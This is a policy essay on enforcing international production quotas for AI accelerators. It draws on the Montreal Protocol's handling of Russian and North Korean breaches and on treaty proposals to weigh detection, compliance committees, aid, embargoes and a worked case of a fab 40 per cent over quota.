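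Leaking gas exposed the hidden CFC-11 plants, but a finished chip releases nothing that identifies it. Inspectors would have to find a secret fab by looking for what the fab needs to make chips and what the chips need once they are made.

An obvious way to start enforcing a quota is to count lithography machines, including kinds older than EUV. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and each one weighs 165 tons, so its sales records should account for nearly all of them. But Huawei's Chinese manufacturer makes Ascend chips with an older kind of machine, so a count limited to EUV equipment would miss that factory.

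Tracking materials is less revealing, because fabs use the same kind of silicon wafer for AI chips and other advanced chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* explains that these wafers must be extremely pure and smooth. Inspectors could track them as they tracked carbon tetrachloride in Russia, and Al Ramiah and colleagues also propose monitoring key materials.

A fab that operates openly could secretly make AI chips on lines used for other advanced logic chips, much as plants built for HCFC-22 could make CFC-11. In 2025, about 88 per cent of advanced logic production went to customers other than the four largest AI chip designers. If fabs secretly switched 1 per cent of that production to AI chips for those designers, the designers' supply would rise by about 7 per cent.

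An unexplained order for advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory would be a stronger warning than an unexplained order for silicon, because a cheat would have much less spare supply to draw on. TSMC uses advanced packaging to join the processor to its memory, and Epoch AI tracks the supply of wafers for this process. The four designers used over 90 per cent of this packaging and over 90 per cent, by value, of the world's high-bandwidth memory. A cheat that took all the rest could add only about 11 per cent to their supply.

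Analysts already use memory in this way. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the memory available to it:

| Memory source | Ascend chips |
|---|---|
| More common, slower memory | 750,000 |
| Old stockpiles and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Half of these chips use no high-bandwidth memory. Huawei designed them for work that needs less of it and accepted slower data transfer. Inspectors who tracked only the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia uses would have missed 750,000 chips.

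Electricity use can reveal where accelerators are running. Each draws about 1,000 watts at full load, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts, plus more for cooling. Inspectors could compare a data centre's power supply with the number of chips registered there. But chips in a warehouse draw no power, so inspectors wouldn't detect a stockpile this way until somebody switched it on.

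## What a similar procedure would do for a fab quota

If inspectors find that a fab has made too many accelerators, governments still have to decide how to respond. A committee like the Protocol's could establish the facts and agree on a plan for returning to the quota. But the foreign aid and trade limits that helped close Russia's plants would have much less effect on a country that makes advanced chips. The Protocol's process would also be far too slow. On Russia's timetable, a single fab running 40 per cent over its quota would make 2.5 million extra accelerators before it stopped.

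### Compliance bodies in existing proposals

Researchers who design compliance bodies for AI agreements have borrowed mostly from arms control. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put an Executive Council in charge, made up at first of the United States and China. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware.

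Under the Protocol, an accused country normally has three months to reply, and the harshest measure against it is to suspend its rights. The Protocol also helps poorer countries pay for compliance. Under the draft treaty, the main reward for members would be permission to make, buy and use chips under supervision.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper about AI models that anyone can download, proposes responses closer to the Protocol's list. A violator would first have to fix the problem under tighter monitoring. If it did not, it would lose its certification. Serious or repeated violations would lead to referral to an international enforcement body, possible export controls and the loss of shared computing power. These steps have a fixed order, unlike those on the Protocol's list, so a violator could not complain, as Russia did, that the others had skipped to the harshest one.

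In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes an international agency for AI and a "Secure Chips Agreement". Members would not export large quantities of the best chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. That would put pressure on countries that buy chips, but very little on a country whose own fab had exceeded a quota.

Binding arbitration is another possible model. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the World Trade Organization, where members can take each other to a dispute panel. But Victor found in 1996 that governments had never used the dispute procedures in environmental treaties, despite many breaches. A standing committee can take up a case without waiting for one government to accuse another.

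*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that international proposals rely on technology that is not ready, such as on-chip meters that record how much computing a chip does. A production quota depends less on such technology than a limit on training does, because inspectors can count chips before they leave the factory.

### Self-reporting

Russia and its neighbours reported themselves partly because they needed money. Victor notes that none of the five acted entirely voluntarily. The GEF would not fund more projects in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine until the Committee had broadly approved their plans. The Committee also ignored the countries' unpaid contributions to the Multilateral Fund, and Victor thinks raising the matter might have discouraged them from coming forward.

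A government that lets a fab exceed its quota to gain an advantage in AI has no comparable reason to confess. Confessing would reveal to its rivals how many chips it had and give them an excuse to match it. A treaty could penalize a declared excess less than a concealed one, for example by deducting the declared excess from the next year's quota and deducting double for a concealed one. Even then, governments would probably report mostly honest mistakes, such as a fab getting more working chips from each wafer than planned.

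### A small committee

The Implementation Committee could handle difficult cases partly because most of its ten members had little at stake in them. A chip committee could easily hire technical advisers, but it would have more trouble finding neutral governments with influence over the countries that matter.

The Protocol's rule that members step aside from their own cases would also be awkward. If China stepped aside from a Chinese case, the United States would be judging its main rival, and China would do the same in an American case. A committee drawn from countries that make few chips would avoid this, but the two powers might ignore the committee.

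Taiwan makes most of the world's accelerators but could hardly join as an ordinary member. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement would subject Taiwan to a chip committee's findings without necessarily giving it a seat on the committee.

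A treaty should also say who serves if governments cannot agree on new members, because a country under investigation might welcome a delay. The recent dispute over seats on the Implementation Committee lasted eight months, from November 2025 to 14 July 2026 (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group*, 2026; UNEP, *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties*, 2026).

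### A plan with yearly targets

Yearly targets suited the Protocol because countries already reported their data once a year, and ozone depletion depends on what accumulates over decades. But the Parties were slow to act on missed targets. In UNEP's *Decision XXXII/6*, North Korea promised to cut its HCFC consumption to 58 ODP tonnes in 2021 and 33.2 in 2023. It was still in breach in 2021, and the Parties dealt with that breach in late 2024, in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/16*.

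For chips, a delay of that length would make the targets nearly useless. Under the Protocol's reporting rules, if a fab began exceeding its quota in January, the excess might not appear in the data until the end of September the following year. A fab making 400,000 accelerators a year over its quota would have made 700,000 extra by then.

Targets for chips could cover months instead of years, because the wafer logs that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would provide data almost immediately. But shorter periods would not help if the targets were as loose as Russia's in 1996.

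### Aid for a rich producer

Aid worked in Russia because the government was short of money and the mostly idle plants had little business left to lose. The leading chip producers, by contrast, are rich, and their fabs are full. In July 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described the company's advanced packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). That September, capacity on its most advanced production lines was also tight (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

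Suppose donors wanted to pay a producer to give up 400,000 accelerators a year. At $40,000 each, those chips would sell for $16 billion a year. If the payment equalled about nine and a half months of sales, as it did in Russia, it would be about $12.7 billion, roughly 500 times what donors set aside for all seven Russian enterprises. By comparison, contributions to the Multilateral Fund had totalled $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024).

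Even $12.7 billion is probably too low. The fab would receive only part of the $40,000, but chip designers and memory makers would also lose sales and might want compensation. Chipmakers would be giving up a growing business, unlike the Russian plants, whose business was dying. And if a government wants the chips for its own military or AI companies, a payment based on lost sales may not be enough, whatever its size.

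Access to restricted technology may be a better incentive than money. Export controls prevent China from freely buying the best accelerators or lithography machines, and it might accept a quota in return for access to them. The other members could grant that access in stages, much as the GEF paid out its grants.

But lithography machines would be a risky form of aid, because they could keep making chips for many years after China left the treaty. Scher and colleagues recognise this risk in their draft, which presumes that members may sell chips to one another but requires the Council's unanimous approval for sales of chipmaking equipment. Computing time in monitored data centres abroad would be safer still, since the other members could cut it off at once, but it would be worth less to a government that wanted to be independent.

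Aid also has to come after compliance. The Parties noted in UNEP's *Decision XXVI/15* that the Multilateral Fund had already approved $22.9 million for North Korea. North Korea still exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019, and the Parties could not use money it had already received as leverage.

### Trade limits on a supplier that buyers need

Other industrialised countries lost very little by refusing Russian CFCs. From 1996 their own limits ruled out nearly all imports of new CFCs, and substitutes were on sale. Developing countries could keep buying from Russia, or turn to China and India.

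Buyers of accelerators have no such choice. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and other designers were short of supply in July 2026 because they depended on TSMC's limited capacity. If a fab made 1.4 million accelerators a year against a quota of one million, and other countries refused all its chips, those countries would lose the equivalent of nearly a quarter of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026. Many governments would therefore look for a reason not to take part.

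They could instead refuse only the 400,000 extra chips. If each legal chip had an entry in a registry, data centres in member countries could turn away any chip without one. Buyers would lose only chips they had no right to. This would deter a fab from breaking its quota to earn more from exports, but it would not stop a government from keeping the extra chips at home, which is the more dangerous case.

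Cutting off a fab's supplies is more promising. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that there are so few suppliers of chipmaking machines and memory, and so few fabs, that governments could halt production of new chips if they had to. An embargo on memory would take effect sooner than one on machines, because each new accelerator needs more memory, while a fab can keep using the machines it already has.

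The effect would depend on which country had broken the quota. China has less to lose from an embargo than Taiwan or South Korea, because exporters already deny it the most advanced lithography machines. North Korea likewise had little to lose when the Parties suspended its trade in HCFCs, since it officially had none. An embargo on American fabs would need help from allies that rely on the United States for defence.

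Each embargo would also weaken the next one by encouraging countries to build their own suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that shared export controls also seem hard to protect against a member that later decides to break the agreement. Trade pressure is therefore probably best kept as a threat and used rarely.

### Overruling a single objector

The Parties could overrule Russia in 1995 because it was the only country objecting and would have lost more by leaving than by staying. A small chip producer might be in the same position. The United States and China would not be, since a quota could hardly survive if either left. Each could also probably find at least one other country to object with it, and under the Protocol the Parties' practice was to overrule only a lone objector.

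At the other extreme, the draft by Scher and colleagues would require consensus for the Council's decisions and for inspections of suspected sites, so either power could block an inspection of its own fabs. Each would still use its own intelligence services to watch the other, and the draft allows a country to take protective action without the Council's prior approval. In a case against one of the two powers, enforcement would therefore come from the threat of action by the other.

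The Multilateral Fund's voting rule falls between these two approaches. According to the Stimson Center, its executive committee needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of the donor countries and most of the recipients. A chip committee could likewise require majorities of both producers and buyers. If the producers' group had at least three members, no single producer could then block a decision. But the vote would not force a great power to comply.

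### Payment only when every plant complies

Payment depended on all seven Russian enterprises closing, so none of them could stay open and take over the others' customers. This was workable because one government could force a reluctant enterprise to close. The same rule could work inside one company or country. TSMC, for example, might lose some of its benefits under the treaty if any of its fabs exceeded its quota. It would then have no reason to hold production down at an inspected fab and raise it at another, and it has enough control over its fabs to keep each one within its quota.

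The rule would be dangerous between rival states. If American companies' benefits depended on Chinese fabs' compliance as well as their own, China could hurt them by breaking its own limit. The two countries might do better to cut output in small steps, each waiting for inspectors to confirm the other's last cut. The rule is also less necessary between companies, because competing fabs are full and could not quickly take over a large order.

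### A hypothetical fab 40 per cent over its quota

A hypothetical fab has a quota of 1,000,000 accelerators a year but makes 1,400,000 with its government's approval, exceeding its quota by 40 per cent, as Chimprom did in 1997. The excess is 400,000 accelerators a year, or about 33,300 a month.

The case then follows Russia's timetable. The government gives its warning at the start of October 1994, the other members reach a decision 14 months later, and the fab returns to its quota at the end of 2000. The table also shows what would happen if output surged late or the procedure were faster.

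| Version of the case | Months over quota | Extra accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's timetable | 75 | 2,500,000 |
| Russia's timetable, with output doubling in the last two years | 75 | 4,409,000 |
| Decision after six months, then Russia's wait for a halt | 67 | 2,233,000 |
| Halt after six months | 6 | 200,000 |
| Halt after six months, with output doubled throughout | 6 | 900,000 |

Russia's output rose to 1.32 times its earlier level in 1999 and 2.04 times in 2000. If the fab's output surges at the same rate, it makes about 1,852,000 accelerators in the first year and 2,857,000 in the second, exceeding two years' quota by 2,709,000. The previous 51 months add another 1,700,000 to the excess.

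About four-fifths of the excess in the basic case is produced after the decision. If the members decided in six months but the fab took as long to stop as Russia's plants did, they would prevent only 267,000 extra accelerators, or 11 per cent of the total. A faster decision therefore helps little unless production stops soon afterwards.

The 2.5 million extra accelerators would equal about an eighth of all the AI chips the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Even the 200,000 made in six months could be enough for a frontier AI project. To prevent that, inspectors would have to stop the extra chips from leaving the factory, because a committee meeting afterwards would act too late.

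About six years also passed between North Korea's breach in 2019 and the suspension of its trade in 2025, so Russia's timetable is not the only slow one, though the country's economic collapse may make it look like an unfair example. The calculation overstates Russia's delay in one respect, because Russia reported staying within its limits until January 1996. If we count only the five years from then until the halt, the fab's excess is 2 million.

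The surge would be hard to reproduce today because fabs have little spare packaging or memory to use. A strict quota could change that if companies kept building fabs and packaging plants while their permitted output stayed the same. They would then have idle capacity, as Russia's plants did, and could raise production quickly if the agreement broke down. Scher and colleagues would let the Council limit yearly production partly because they fear such a breakout. But a limit on output alone would not remove the idle capacity, so governments would also need to control new plants and machines.

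### Rules to agree on before the quota starts

The CFC record suggests six rules for a fab quota, though there is a serious objection to each of them.

Exemptions should be few, because smugglers used the Protocol's exemptions for recycled CFCs and sales to developing countries as cover. A fab quota should count every accelerator above the agreed performance threshold, whoever buys it. One objection is that no great power would sign without a military exemption. The treaty could partly address this by counting military chips at the factory without tracking where they went. Inspectors would then know the total, but not how many the military had bought. A rival might still worry about how the untracked chips were being used.

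Licensing should start on the first day, because even a week's gap was enough for Nepal's traders to place huge orders for CFCs. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country would give 14 days' notice of every chip transfer and wait for approval. But a new licensing office will make mistakes, and a backlog could hold up lawful deliveries and turn buyers against the treaty. Governments could reduce that risk with a trial period, though it would also give buyers time to hoard chips.

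Inspectors should count chips at the plant, because the Implementation Committee's reliance on national figures would be a much greater weakness if a government had approved the excess production. Existing proposals do not fully cover this. Koopmanschap and Barten list three that would inspect fabs, but the two that would cap production are not among them, although both include some monitoring of factories. Inspections could also reveal a fab's methods, which are among the most valuable trade secrets in industry.

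Arms control offers a partial answer to the problem of secrecy. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors at the gates of former missile factories could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left, but could not enter the factories. Chips are too small and too alike for checks at the gate to be enough, so inspectors would probably have to count them during testing or packaging. They would not need to see how the fab prints its circuits, though they might see packaging methods, which are also valuable secrets.

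National waivers need a firm limit. In 1997, Russia's regulator approved Chimprom's overrun from a reserve equal to 73 per cent of all the plants' quotas. A reserve of the same proportion would give the hypothetical fab's government about 730,000 accelerators, enough to approve the extra 400,000. A treaty might allow a waiver of 2 per cent, or 20,000 accelerators, and deduct it from the following year's quota. Governments would object that they need more freedom in an emergency, such as the war in which Israel exceeded its HCFC limit. But rivals would fear a government that wanted extra AI chips during a war.

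Safeguards against a rush to produce before closure are harder to design. Russia's plants doubled their output before they shut, and Bangladesh's imports surged in the years that determined its future limit. To avoid rewarding a surge, governments could base quotas and payments on output from before the negotiations began. But with computing power growing 2.5 times a year, a limit based on AI chip output two years earlier would cut production by 84 per cent. A baseline from the last few months before the talks would be more acceptable, provided that producers had not anticipated them. Governments could also keep any reserve for repairs in sealed warehouses so that nobody could use it to get around the quota.

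The agreement that sets the quota should also set the penalties, as Victor advises, because governments that have already accepted strict limits have good reason to keep the penalties light. The best objection is that negotiating both together could prevent any agreement, since the United States and China might accept a quota with vague penalties but refuse one with strict penalties.

Member governments might accept an automatic deduction more easily than sanctions. If inspectors certified that a fab had made 400,000 chips over its quota, its quota for the next year would fall from 1,000,000 to 600,000 without a vote. Its government could still ignore the lower quota. The other members would then have to cut off the fab's supplies, raise their own output to match, or accept the breach.
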